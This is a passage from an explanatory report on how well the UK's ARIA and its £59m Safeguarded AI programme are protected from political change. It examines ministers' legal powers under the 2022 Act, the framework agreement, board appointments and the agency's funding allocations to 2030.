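# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the protection of research from political change

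## What is ARIA, and what does it mean to be at arm's length from government?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high chance of failure but a very large benefit if it succeeds. Parliament created it by an Act of 2022, and it opened in January 2023. Taxpayers fund it through a government department, but ministers do not choose its projects. ARIA's founders wanted it free of ordinary government, which they thought stifled unusual research. One of its programmes is Safeguarded AI, a £59m effort that began by looking for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. Political change has already begun to test ARIA's arrangement with government. Britain has had three prime ministers since ARIA opened, and three departments in turn have been responsible for it.

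### Departments and the bodies they sponsor

A government department, such as the Treasury, is a part of the state that ministers run directly. Much of the state's work goes on further out, in arm's-length bodies: public organisations that government funds and answers for, but whose daily decisions ministers do not take. The government's guidance page *Public bodies* lists three types. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, legally remains part of its department. A non-ministerial department, such as HM Revenue & Customs, is a department without a minister of its own. A non-departmental public body is not a department at all, and works within a strategic framework that ministers set. The Environment Agency is one of these, and so is ARIA. (The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, has no such distance. It sits inside a department.)

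Each arm's-length body has a sponsor department, the ministry that funds it, appoints its board and answers for it in Parliament. *Public bodies*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the usual arrangements. Ministers set the body's objectives, often in a yearly letter to its chair. The department and the body negotiate a framework agreement, a normally public document that sets out how much independence the body has and what it must report. The chief executive makes the day-to-day decisions and may have to defend them before Parliament. The department sets the body's budget from the money Parliament votes the department each year. The Treasury must approve any spending that is novel or contentious, which might include much adventurous research.

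A sponsor department keeps some control over an arm's-length body because it may have to answer for the body's failures. The department's most senior official remains ultimately accountable to Parliament for how the body performs, according to the National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021). The degree of independence therefore differs from body to body. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm’s-Length Body (ALB)* describes these organisations as "closely aligned, but distinct from their sponsor departments", and does not set a single level of independence for them.

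### How researchers usually get public money

ARIA is a small exception in a system dominated by another non-departmental public body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). UKRI dates from 2018 and brings together seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which supports research in English universities. According to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), it is the country's largest single public funder of research, with a budget of £9.6bn in 2023-24. UKRI gives some of that to universities as block grants, set by formula, and awards much of the rest through competitions. It announces a funding opportunity, researchers write proposals, outside experts review and rank them, and senior UKRI officials authorise the awards. UKRI decided on 28,866 applications this way in 2023-24. The average competitive grant in 2022-23 was about £0.5m.

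The Haldane principle, named after the politician Richard Haldane, is that researchers rather than ministers should choose which projects get money. Britain puts it into practice through peer review, in which other experts in the field judge proposals. Since 2017 the principle has had a rather mild statutory form, which is that decisions on individual proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. A minister must have regard to this when giving UKRI money or directions for its research councils.

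People have long disagreed about how much the Haldane principle rules out. *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a post on the science-policy blog Soft Machines, separates a strong reading, on which nobody outside science should steer it, from a weak one, on which peer review decides individual proposals while politicians may decide larger questions of strategy. Recent governments have favoured the weak reading, which leaves them plenty of room to steer research. The National Audit Office found 105 government policy papers from 2021 to 2024, across 13 departments, in which ministers expected UKRI to play some part or its work contributed to their aims. Nobody had ranked these demands or collected them in one place.

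Before ARIA existed, a British scientist with an unusual idea had to persuade a panel of established experts, and the proposal had a better chance if it also fitted a recent government priority.

### Where ARIA came from

Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Boris Johnson when Johnson was prime minister, is the person most responsible for ARIA. He modelled it on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which President Eisenhower set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellite had caught the United States by surprise. ARPA became DARPA in 1972, when "Defense" was added to its name. It is famous for helping to bring about the internet, GPS and self-driving cars, according to The Conversation's *ARPA*.

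Cummings told MPs on the Science and Technology Committee in March 2021 that Johnson had visited him at home on the Sunday before taking office in 2019 (*A new UK research funding agency*, 2021). Cummings said Johnson replied "Deal" when he named four conditions for joining him in Downing Street: getting Brexit done, doubling the science budget, creating "some ARPA-like entity", and supporting Cummings in changing how Whitehall works.

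He told the MPs that nearly all science funders measure the same things, chiefly papers, impose the same forms, and get about the same results. He said a few organisations had worked on other principles and been extraordinarily productive, naming the wartime Manhattan Project, the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge and the ARPA of the 1960s. In his view, bureaucracies tend to destroy such places and drive away the people who run them. He therefore thought a new agency was worth having only if it was decisively different, which required "extreme freedom": no standard procurement rules, no civil service pay scales, no Treasury business cases, and no ministers involved in its spending decisions. He wanted it to have a director and at most four trustees, and would sooner have dropped the idea than put the agency inside UKRI. He cited the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum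 computing, as an example of what the existing system misses. Deutsch had recently asked his old funders whether they would back his original idea today, and they said there was no chance.

The examples are all famous successes, so they cannot show how often agencies with the same freedom fail. Even the central example, ARPA, is disputed. Terence Kealey, a long-standing critic of state funding for science, argued in *History suggests the ‘British ARPA’ will be a wasteful failure* (2021) that ARPA grew out of one failure of the US government and led only to more. UKRI, meanwhile, does not admit to being timid, and has told its staff that it will take high risks with research grants where the rewards could be high. The National Audit Office found that some of the staff it consulted (14 in focus groups, 22 in a survey) had no clear idea of this, but that sample is too small to settle whether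 UKRI could have done ARIA's job.

The MPs also had worries. Katherine Fletcher asked how five people would avoid being fooled by cranks, and Cummings answered that you had to pick the five very carefully. Carol Monaghan asked what would keep extreme freedom from turning into extreme cronyism. He replied that the Manhattan Project had spent vast sums through handshake deals with very little corruption, and that the Pentagon's later, heavier procurement rules had made matters worse. Graham Stringer thought the draft law already gave ministers too much control, and Cummings agreed.

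James Phillips, a neuroscientist who worked on ARIA as a Downing Street adviser, later described the politics in *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview with the policy newsletter Statecraft. The Conservatives' 2019 manifesto promised £800m for a high-risk, high-reward research agency, so when officials objected that the plan was risky, Phillips and his colleagues could reply that the country had voted for risk. Labour wanted ministers to give the agency a mission. Phillips thought this missed the point, because UKRI could already pursue any mission the government could name, while ARIA was meant to find things nobody had thought to ask for. A public body's business case normally specifies its plans years ahead, but Phillips and his colleagues left ARIA's essentially empty and gave the agency's board the main responsibility for the money.

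Even with a prime minister's support, the agency took three years to set up. The government announced its ambition for the agency in the briefing notes to the Queen's Speech of December 2019 and gave the figure of £800m in its research roadmap of July 2020. The pandemic took up much of the time between the two. Cummings told the Science and Technology Committee that in the autumn of 2020 the Treasury suddenly argued that no new law was necessary, because it feared that every other public body would ask for the same exemptions. The Treasury lost the argument, and the government published the bill in March 2021. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill Explanatory Notes*, from the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), ARIA's first sponsor, show that Parliament carried the bill over from one session to the next and that it reached the House of Lords on 8 June.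 The bill received royal assent on 24 February 2022.

The result was a compromise. ARIA is legally separate from the Crown and from UKRI, and ministers cannot abolish it by regulation in its first ten years. But a minister still provides its grant, may attach conditions to it, and appoints most of the non-executive members, who form the majority of its board. Cummings, who had left government by then, told the committee he was not confident about how it would work out.

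### Four things that politics can disturb

An agency's insulation is the degree to which a change of minister or government leaves it undisturbed. Insulation has at least four parts, since a new government can disturb an agency's existence, its funding, its choice of research or its people. Protecting one of these does surprisingly little to protect the other three.

The most visible thing a public body can lose is its existence. The coalition government scrapped over 190 public bodies, nicknamed "quangos" in Britain, in the parliament of 2010 to 2015 (Foster, 2016, *Tidying of the quangos*). But a body can also survive and lose some of the freedom to choose that made it worth having. The United States never closed ARPA, but Cummings complains, based on what people who worked there told him, that it became so much more bureaucratic around 1975 that funding something like the internet got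 far harder.

UKRI's budget is also better protected than its choice of research. In 2024 the government promised to protect record funding for research. In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then UKRI's sponsor, issued a new agreement with it, the *UKRI Framework Document*. One of the agreement's five objectives protects research driven by curiosity alone, and another requires UKRI to align its portfolio with the government's priorities. *UKRI publishes its new five-year strategy*, by the technology trade association techUK, describes the resulting split, with almost half the budget for curiosity-driven work and the other half for high-growth sectors with more immediate outcomes. A large and fairly safe budget therefore did not keep politics out of the choice of subjects, even if the split is sensible.

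The Haldane principle protects the choice between research proposals, but not the number that can be funded. Experts ranked UKRI's 28,866 applications, while a government department set the total budget for the successful ones.

People are the easiest part to overlook. In his Statecraft interview, Phillips describes how he and others argued in the spring of 2020 that quick, cheap Covid tests could do more good than slow, accurate ones if enough people took them. In July senior scientists agreed, the prime minister heard the case, and instructions went out. But the work went to the organisation already running the slower tests. Phillips says the people in charge there were the ones who had blocked the idea, and months of argument about its purpose followed. The decision still stood, but it was not being carried out by the people who understood it. An agency built on the personal judgement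 of a few scientists is also vulnerable if the wrong people run it. Cummings told the MPs that people who can fund research really well may be rarer than Nobel prize winners, and that a bad appointment was the most likely way for ARIA to fail.

### Safeguarded AI and the problem of waiting

Safeguarded AI is a hard case for all four. ARIA chose it through a programme director, a scientist hired for a limited term to design a programme and pick the teams. The original aim was to prove mathematically that an AI system will keep the risk of harm below a stated limit in an environment that researchers have modelled. ARIA has since turned the programme towards verifying software and other critical systems. In August 2026 it also merged the research area from which the programme grew, "Mathematics for Safe AI", into a wider one named "Trust Everything, Everywhere", as The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces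 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026) reported.

A minister who funds research of this sort may see a successor get the credit. When the government set up ARIA, BEIS's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) warned that the returns on its programmes might be highly uncertain and that success might not come "for some years". Safety research is especially hard to defend in a budget negotiation because its success consists largely of accidents that do not happen, whereas researchers developing a drug or a chip can at least show a prototype halfway through. If the work is too early for private investors to profit from, there may also be no other funder to take over when a government loses interest.

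Meanwhile, the ministers ARIA must persuade keep changing. The department that wrote ARIA's law lost its science brief less than two weeks after the agency opened, when DSIT was created on 7 February 2023 (DSIT, 2026). In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister and moved science to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Ben Johnson, a former adviser to several science ministers, predicted "a period of policy flux, if not fundamental policy redesign" in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026). The Institute for Government complained that DSIT had only just recovered from the last reorganisation and warned of more uncertainty and a loss of focus. Neither change altered ARIA's legal status, but each gave the decisions on its grant and board to different ministers,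 who had not chosen Safeguarded AI and would have to learn why it existed.

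## What can ministers legally do to ARIA?

Ministers have little legal power over which research ARIA funds, but considerable power over its money and its board. These powers and their limits are set out in UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), which has fourteen sections and three schedules. The Act gives powers to "the Secretary of State", meaning whichever senior minister is responsible for ARIA at the time. Because it names no department, it did not need amending when ARIA changed departments in 2023 and 2026.

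Ministers have also promised in writing to use these powers sparingly. The longest set of promises is in the *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) between ARIA and DSIT, its sponsor department. The document has no legal force of its own, but both sides agreed to work within it.

### Permission to fail

Under section 3 of the Act, ARIA may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. ARIA needs this permission because its chief executive, as accounting officer, answers to Parliament for value for money, and failed research can look like waste. Section 3 allows the chief executive to reply that Parliament knew most such research would fail. BEIS wrote in its explanatory notes to the Act that ARIA would probably achieve only a small fraction of its goals in full.

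Section 3 does not oblige ARIA to take risks, though. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, writes in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk, which is a little too strong. A future board could legally fund only safe projects, provided it had regard to the benefit for Britain's economy, science or quality of life.

### Grants with conditions

Ministers have the most discretion under section 4 of the Act. They "may" make grants to ARIA, so they may also decline to. They may attach conditions to the grants, including repayment with interest, and the Act does not restrict what the other conditions may cover.

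BEIS expected the grant conditions to be fairly routine. According to its explanatory notes, they are typically set out in letters of allocation and delegation and require things like sound financial management. But BEIS also accepted that conditions could restrict how ARIA supports researchers, borrows money or forms companies. *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*, BEIS's June 2021 memorandum to the House of Lords committee that checks how much power a bill gives ministers, suggested that grant conditions might also help to deal with conflicts of interest among ARIA's members.

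UK Parliament's *Part 3 Research*, which contains the research provisions of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* (2017), lets a minister direct UKRI on how it allocates or spends its grants. No minister can do that to ARIA. But the 2017 Act also places a Haldane duty on ministers that covers the terms of UKRI's grants, and ARIA's Act contains no such duty. ARIA is therefore better protected than UKRI from ministerial orders but, on paper, slightly less protected from conditions attached to its funding.

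A court might refuse to let a minister use grant conditions to recreate a power of direction that Parliament had left out. This argument is plausible, but ARIA could only test it by suing the department that funds ARIA.

### National security and information

Section 5 lets a minister give ARIA binding directions if he or she considers them "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security". The minister could tell ARIA to stop a particular activity or partnership. Apart from directions on how ARIA draws up its accounts, this is the only power in the Act to give it orders. In its memorandum, BEIS argued that a minister would have to respond urgently and privately if, for example, a hostile party sought an association with ARIA, which is why Parliament gets no vote on a direction.

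This limit is weaker than it looks, because the Act does not define national security and leaves the judgement to the minister, and courts tend to defer to ministers on the subject. A minister would find it hard to make a security case against a programme on plants. It would be easier to make one against research on AI systems that might one day run a power grid, because that research has obvious security implications. The minister would still need a security reason, and could not act just because he or she thought the research was a waste of money.

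Section 6 is about information. ARIA must give a minister whatever he or she requests in connection with the minister's functions towards it, even if ARIA has promised somebody else confidentiality. The only exceptions are for data protection and legal privilege. The UK government and the three devolved governments describe these rights as "strictly limited" in BEIS's *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*. That seems optimistic, since one of the minister's functions is to fund ARIA, and the grant pays for nearly everything ARIA does. The framework document goes further than the Act and gives the department access to all of ARIA's records and personnel. (The public has no such access, because ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law.)

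### Appointments, removals and pay

Schedule 1 of the Act divides power over people between the minister, the chair and ARIA itself.

| Post | Who appoints | Minister's power to refuse or remove | Who sets the pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair and most other non-executives | The minister | May remove on any ground the minister "considers appropriate" | The minister |
| Government Chief Scientific Adviser | Sits on the board automatically | None under the Act | No pay from ARIA |
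| Chief executive and other executives | The chair, after consulting the non-executives | Only for national security | The chair, with the minister's consent |
| Other staff, including programme directors | ARIA | None | ARIA, with the minister's consent |

A minister appointed the first chief executive and set the salary. The chair's power to appoint first applied to the second chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who started in February 2026. One passage of ARIA's annual report lists the chief executive among the minister's appointees, but a later passage is consistent with the Act. A chief executive may serve at most two five-year terms.

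The executives are therefore well protected from ministers, but the non-executives who choose them are not. The Act lets the Secretary of State remove a non-executive for missing meetings for six months, for being unfit for the job, or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", a ground so broad that the other two are almost redundant.

Ministers may not need to remove anyone to change ARIA's board, because members' terms expire. According to the dates ARIA publishes, Sarah Hunter's term ends in January 2028, Stephen Cohen's in January 2029, Kate Bingham's in January 2030, Max Jaderberg's and Nick McKeown's in April 2030, and Clifford's in August 2030. Strive Masiyiwa resigned in May 2026, which left a seat that ministers could fill immediately. By autumn 2030, ministers will have had the chance to replace or reappoint every non-executive. The department can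 also observe the board. Its director general for science attended three of the four regular board meetings in 2025-26 as an observer, and the framework document makes the same official responsible for evaluating the chair each year.

Ministers also have a less obvious power over pay. A minister may refuse consent to an executive's appointment only on national security grounds, but the Act sets no such limit on refusing consent to the executive's salary or to the pay of other staff. A minister who cannot block a scientist's appointment could therefore still legally refuse the salary needed to recruit them.

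In practice the government has agreed to much of ARIA's pay in advance. DSIT approved ARIA's original pay policy, although changes may need fresh approval. In September 2022 the Chancellor also let ARIA exceed the Treasury's usual thresholds for senior pay in 24 posts until 2032. Four are executive posts, and the other twenty are for programme managers, scientific staff and heads of units. ARIA uses this freedom to pay its chief executive between £380,000 and £385,000 a year before bonuses.

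### What the framework document adds

The framework document promises ARIA "maximum autonomy over its research and project choice". It lets ARIA, rather than ministers, choose programmes, and reserves decisions on projects for people with technical expertise. Its controls are mostly on money and procedure.

It contains no spending limits in pounds. ARIA's financial freedoms are in a separate delegation letter, which DSIT reviews every year and can replace if the Treasury agrees. ARIA needs prior approval from DSIT, and sometimes from the Treasury, for spending that goes beyond the letter or was not in its annual budget. The usual rule on novel or contentious spending also applies to ARIA, and it covers "repercussive" spending, which other public bodies might treat as a precedent.

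But DSIT accepted that investing in novel or contentious research should not count as novel or contentious spending, so ARIA can fund such research without asking permission. It might still need permission to use an unusual funding method.

ARIA is also exempt from most business-case approvals. It had to clear one business case with the Treasury for the whole of its first funding settlement, and no others with either the Treasury or the department. The *Independent Review of the DSIT business case and approvals process* found that the ordinary process could take well over a year, and that a sample of business cases averaged 249 pages. One senior official estimated that an idea from a research council needed 13 approvals and more than two and a half years to become a working programme. But the framework document grants ARIA's exemption only for the length of the settlement announced in 2020.

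In return, ARIA reports to the department every month on its cash forecasts, the grant it has drawn, and its actual and expected spending. It publishes a three-year strategy, an annual corporate plan, audited accounts and the names of those it funds, except where national security is at stake. The Secretary of State and the director general each meet the chair at least twice a year to discuss performance. ARIA decides what goes into its strategy and plan, and controls the timing and content of its announcements.

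The framework document is easy to amend. DSIT's web page for it, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), records an addition in April 2023, two months after publication, saying that ARIA would have regard to its projects' contribution to Britain's climate targets, "without prejudice" to its freedoms. The addition is harmless, but a less friendly government could try to add its own priorities in the same way.

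The document is also easy to neglect. The two sides were supposed to review and update it by January 2026, but ARIA still cites the February 2023 version in its July 2026 annual report. ARIA therefore seems to be working under an agreement that is overdue for review and was made with a department that no longer exists.

The four governments made a broader promise in their agreement on ARIA's independence: not to direct its funding "through legislation or other means". None of them may seek a larger role in setting ARIA's priorities unless the other three approve. Sarah Hodgetts, the senior official in charge of the plans, said in 2022 that ministers had "signed in blood" to protect ARIA from interference (Research Professional News, *Officials are “trying to protect” new agency from themselves*). But BEIS and the other signatories called the agreement a statement of political intent and did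 not mean courts to enforce it, so a minister who broke it would anger the other three governments but probably not face legal action.

### Closing ARIA altogether

Section 8 allows a minister to dissolve ARIA by regulations, a form of law that ministers write under powers in an existing Act. The ten-year bar on such regulations runs until 24 February 2032. After that, a minister who wants to dissolve ARIA must consult it and anyone else they think appropriate, and under section 10 both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations. The Houses can accept or reject the draft but do not normally amend it. The regulations could transfer ARIA's contracts and property to another body, cancel its liabilities, compensate people who lose out, and remove ARIA's name from other laws.

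BEIS said in its memorandum that it wanted this power in case science funding policy changed. It thought regulations were suitable because the question was a simple yes or no, and because both Houses would have to vote.

The bar does not quite guarantee ARIA ten years of safety, because it stops a minister from making the regulations early but not from announcing a plan or starting the consultation in 2031. The framework document also schedules ARIA's first formal review for 2032, so a minister who wanted to argue for closure might soon have an official report to cite. Before then, the department can hold an interim review only if ARIA agrees.

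More importantly, the bar does not bind Parliament. No British Parliament can prevent a later one from changing the law, so a government with a majority could at any time pass an Act to repeal the 2022 Act or delete only the ten-year bar. The House of Lords can usually delay a government bill by about a year but cannot block it for good. For example, the government is currently seeking to abolish NHS England, the body that runs much of the health service in England, mainly through the bill described in The King's Fund's *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)* (2026).

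The bar makes closing ARIA harder. A new Act takes up parliamentary time that ministers want for other things, and it gives opponents several stages at which to object. ARIA's own bill took almost a year to pass. For an agency of ARIA's size, that may be enough to deter most governments, though adding a few clauses to a larger bill would be much easier.

### A minister who wants one programme stopped

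Suppose a new minister thinks ARIA's AI safety programme wastes money and wants to stop it but keep the rest of ARIA.

| Lever | Open or closed? | Obstacle or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order ARIA to stop the programme | Closed | The Act contains no general power of direction |
| Give a national security direction | Closed without a security reason | A false reason invites a court case and frightens other researchers |
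| Refuse approval for contentious spending | Mostly closed | Contentious research does not count as contentious spending |
| Demand information | Open | Stops nothing, but helps the minister build a case |
| Put a condition on the grant | Probably open | Breaks two written promises and might not survive in court |
| Cut the grant | Open | ARIA chooses what to drop |
| Refuse consent to pay | Open | Slow, and hard to aim at one programme |
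| Replace the chair and non-executives | Open | Takes years if the minister waits for terms to end, and causes a row otherwise |
| Dissolve ARIA | Closed until 24 February 2032 | Needs consultation and two votes, and ends every other programme too |
| Pass a new Act | Open to a government with a majority | Takes parliamentary time and draws attention to the dispute |

The minister would probably start by complaining. Under the framework document, the department's top official must make sure that ministers' concerns reach the board, and must seek "explanations and assurances that appropriate action has been taken". If the board explains that it disagrees and carries on, the minister has no legal response. The framework's dispute procedure does not help ARIA much, since it ends with senior officials of the department. The chair also knows that the minister will decide on his reappointment.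 This kind of pressure takes the minister almost no effort, and no law could easily prevent it.

If complaining failed, a minister could gradually change the board by filling each vacancy with someone who shared the minister's doubts, and by appointing a new chair in 2030 at the latest. The board agrees ARIA's annual plan. The Act does not mention programme directors, who have only the authority that ARIA delegates to them, so a new board could take back the decision on the safety programme.

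The chief executive might object that stopping halfway would waste public money. In that case he or she would have to refuse the board's instruction and inform the department. But the framework document allows the minister to side with the board and direct the chief executive to comply. Executives also have only three months' notice, and the chair appoints their successors. Every step would be lawful, and the minister would never have given ARIA itself an order. But the plan would take several years, and ministers often leave a job sooner than that. It would also require respectable people who are willing to join a board in order to restrain it.

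A minister who wanted to stop the Safeguarded AI programme quickly would use ARIA's grant. The minister could attach a condition that ARIA spend none of the grant on the programme. ARIA could then comply, go to court, or look for money elsewhere. UK Parliament gave ARIA the power to accept gifts, so a donor could in principle take over the funding, unless the minister had added a condition against that too. The minister could instead cut the grant by roughly what the programme costs. This is legally much safer, because a court is unlikely to object to a smaller grant. But ARIA had fifteen programmes in March 2026, and without a condition on the remaining money it could keep Safeguarded AI and close a different one.

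## How secure is ARIA's money?

ARIA's money is fairly secure for a year at a time and much less secure after that. On paper it has £1.22bn for the four years to March 2030, but no law guarantees any of it, and a government can cut it without passing a new Act.

### From a promise to a payment

The Treasury first sets departments' budgets for several years ahead in a spending review. Martin Smith (2025) of Wellcome, a charity that funds research, observed in *Spending Review 2025* that these reviews produce big numbers whose implications are sometimes unclear. One reason is that a review mainly settles each department's total and leaves much of the split between that department's agencies until later.

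The department then divides the money. For UKRI, the larger funder, the board agrees its advice on the division, the Secretary of State decides on the budget, and the department issues a delegation letter (UKRI process map, 2024). ARIA's chief executive receives a similar letter.

Parliament approves the money one year at a time through documents called Estimates, which cap what the department and its agencies may spend. MPs almost never reject an Estimate. The department then pays ARIA its grant during the year.

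A later government can cut ARIA's money at every step. A chancellor can reopen a settlement by holding a new spending review, as new governments usually do. The Secretary of State can give ARIA a smaller share of an unchanged departmental budget. Ministers can ask Parliament for less in the next Estimate, or revise the current one partway through the year. The department can also pay ARIA less than Parliament has authorised, because an Estimate is only a ceiling and under the Act a minister "may" make grants but does not have to.

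The department's allocation is probably the weakest point, because one minister can change it quickly and without much publicity. When DSIT (2025) published its research plans to 2029–30, it asked readers to treat the figures as a guide and said it wanted to be able to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". That test is reasonable for most spending but awkward for an agency that expects most of its research to fail.

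ARIA's budget has a little protection because the Treasury counts almost all of it as capital, including the cost of running the agency, and departments generally cannot use capital budgets for day-to-day spending such as salaries. But a minister could still move the money to other research, some of which has a stronger claim. The Met Office's allocation, for example, rises from £327m to £456m in 2027–28 because the department has a contract to pay for a supercomputer.

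### Unspent money

ARIA does not appear to have an automatic right to keep unspent money. Its spending limit lasts for one financial year, from April to March. DSIT's plans allow money to move between years through a Treasury scheme called Budget Exchange, which lets a department give up an expected underspend in return for a larger budget the following year. But the scheme is for departments, so ARIA would have to persuade its sponsor, DSIT, to use it on ARIA's behalf.

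ARIA's spending is hard to predict. It overspent a small budget by £3.1m in 2024–25 and underspent a much larger one by £31.7m in 2025–26. ARIA's 2025–26 annual report defends the underspend on the grounds that an agency that stops weak projects should not try to spend up to its limit. That is better than rushing to spend the rest before the financial year ends in March, but a Treasury official looking for savings might conclude that ARIA can manage with less.

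ARIA also ended that year with £13.1m in the bank, but that cash does not raise the next year's spending limit. ARIA owed £35.5m at the time, mostly for research that teams had already done, and was relying on the next year's grant to pay them.

### The £800m and the £1bn

The government first promised ARIA money in 2020, when it announced £800m. According to *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*, by the technology news site ITPro, this covers the five years from 2023 to 2028. ARIA has spent the money far more slowly than that suggests. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) says that the agency started later than expected, which delayed its spending relative to its original business case. It spent about £8.6m in its first fourteen months, none of it on research. By March 2026 it had spent about £192m in total, less than a quarter of the £800m.

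The second promise came in the June 2025 spending review, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, offered ARIA at least £1bn over four years (Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*, 2025). The Campaign for Science and Engineering, a pressure group, gives the years as 2026–27 to 2029–30 (*R&D in the 2025 Spending Review*, 2025). In October 2025, DSIT planned for somewhat more than the £1bn minimum.

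| Financial year | Limit or planned allocation | Spent | Of which on research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–25 | £27.6m | £30.7m | £16.5m |
| 2025–26 | £183.9m | £152.3m | £128.5m |
| 2026–27 | £220m | | |
| 2027–28 | £300m | | |
| 2028–29 | £300m | | |
| 2029–30 | £400m | | |

The last four allocations add up to £1.22bn, an average of £305m a year. DSIT also said it would look for opportunities to give ARIA more. It had some room to do this. CaSE (2025) calculated that £3.1bn of the department's £58.5bn research budget was still unallocated.

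The £800m and £1bn promises overlap, because part of the £1bn goes towards the £800m. Adding them together would count that money twice. If ARIA spends its whole allocation every year, it will have spent about £712m by March 2028, when the five-year period given by ITPro ends, and will pass £800m a few months later.

Neither the change of prime minister in July 2026 nor any budget since these figures were published appears to have altered them, but DSIT's successor can still revise them. ARIA's accounts, signed on 8 July 2026, rely only on the grant for 2026–27, which the department had already allocated.

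### Money under contract

Public statements about ARIA's money tend to mix different kinds of figures. Ministers announced £1bn, and the department allocated £1.22bn. ARIA had signed research agreements worth £514.1m by March 2026, and had spent £192m in total, including on its own staff and offices. ARIA also refers to money it has "approved", which is a looser commitment than a contract. By March 2025 it had approved £471m for its first seven programmes but had signed agreements for only £219m of that.

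ARIA has little slack in its budget for the current year. In March 2026 it still had to pay £370.4m on signed agreements, including £202.9m due within twelve months. Staff and other running costs had come to about £24m the year before. Together these are slightly more than the £220m allocation for 2026–27, before ARIA signs anything new. Research teams often spend more slowly than planned, so ARIA will not necessarily exceed its limit. But a cut this year would mostly fall on work already under way.

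A signed contract gives a research team only limited protection. Under ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), a team receives money only for eligible costs, up to a maximum sum, and must return unspent money if ARIA asks for it. ARIA reviews each grant every quarter and can then continue, increase, reduce or end it, or change the agreed outputs. The team may not unreasonably refuse changes that ARIA requests to the work or the amount of funding.

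ARIA's research agreements also contain a break clause that lets it stop future payments with 60 days' notice, so its accounts do not class the agreements as "non-cancellable". If the £202.9m falls due evenly over the year, about £33m would fall due during the notice period. ARIA could then avoid paying most of the £370.4m, leaving aside any costs of closing projects down.

The break clause lets ARIA's programme directors stop failing projects and put the money into better ones. It probably also makes it easier for ARIA to sign agreements that last longer than its confirmed funding. But it makes ARIA's budget easier to cut. A minister cannot use the clause directly, because the agreements are with ARIA, but if the minister reduces ARIA's grant, ARIA cannot argue that it is legally bound to spend the money.

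The researchers carry much of this risk. A university that hires someone for three years on an ARIA grant may have to find the salary elsewhere after two months. Small companies may be at greater risk because they have fewer other sources of income. In 2025–26 companies received 21% of ARIA's research awards by value, and 85% of that went to small and medium-sized ones.

### What a one-third cut would do

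Safeguarded AI has £59m over about three and a half years, or roughly £17m a year. That is about 7% of ARIA's budget at £250m a year (£1bn over four years), or about 5.5% at the £305m a year that DSIT later planned.

Cancelling the programme would free only about 0.1% of DSIT's yearly research budget, so a minister who only wants to save money has little reason to target it. Such a minister is more likely to cut ARIA's overall budget and let the agency decide what to drop.

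If a government cut ARIA's £250m annual budget by a third, ARIA would lose £83m a year, enough to fund about five programmes the size of Safeguarded AI. If every programme were cut by a third, Safeguarded AI would fall from £17m a year to about £11m. ARIA would probably not spread the cut evenly, because that would damage good and bad projects alike.

The timing of the cut would determine what ARIA dropped first. If the cut applied to the whole of 2026–27, ARIA's allocation would fall from £220m to about £147m, and it would have to cancel or delay around £80m of contracted work and running costs.

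A cut of the same proportion in 2027–28 would reduce ARIA's allocation from £300m to £200m, which would be much easier to absorb. The agreements ARIA had signed by March 2026 commit it to paying £167.5m after March 2027, spread over up to four years. Even if all of that fell due in 2027–28, ARIA could pay it and still cover running costs at their recent level, but it would have very little left for anything new. The cut would probably fall first on the eight programmes ARIA approved in 2025–26, most of which had barely begun to spend money, and then on the later stages of older programmes for which it had not yet signed contracts.

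Safeguarded AI is one of those older programmes, so it has some protection. Its research area, Mathematics for Safe AI, cost £2.3m in 2024–25 and £14.6m in 2025–26. At least £42m of the programme's £59m was therefore unspent in March 2026, and any of that money ARIA had not put under contract would be the easiest to take away.

ARIA might also protect a promising new programme and use the break clauses on an old one. It already moves money without pressure from ministers. It shifted £18m within Safeguarded AI when the programme changed direction, and in February 2026 it announced £50m for a laboratory to test new AI hardware, almost as much as Safeguarded AI's whole budget. In a year of cuts, Safeguarded AI would have to compete with projects like that laboratory.

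### Funding ends before legal protection does

The next general election is due by August 2029, ARIA's funding plan ends in March 2030, and ministers cannot dissolve ARIA by regulations until 24 February 2032.

The largest allocation, £400m, is for the financial year from April 2029 to March 2030. About a third of the £1.22bn is therefore allocated to the year in which an election must take place, if there has not been one already. A government elected in August 2029 would inherit about seven months of the plan. It could change the funding for those months and would decide ARIA's funding after March 2030.

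For almost two years from April 2030, ARIA will still be protected from dissolution but will have no promised funding. A government that wanted to be rid of it could pay only for its staff and offices, at about £24m a year in 2025–26 prices, and fund no research. It would not have to wait until 2032 or pass an Act to do this.

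## Do arm's-length bodies outlast the ministers who would end them?

Most British arm's-length bodies outlast the minister in charge of them, but many are gone within about ten years. Political scientists have counted how many such bodies end in Britain and the United States, and looked for what predicts it. Their results give a rough idea of ARIA's chances of survival.

### Why a promise needs a separate body

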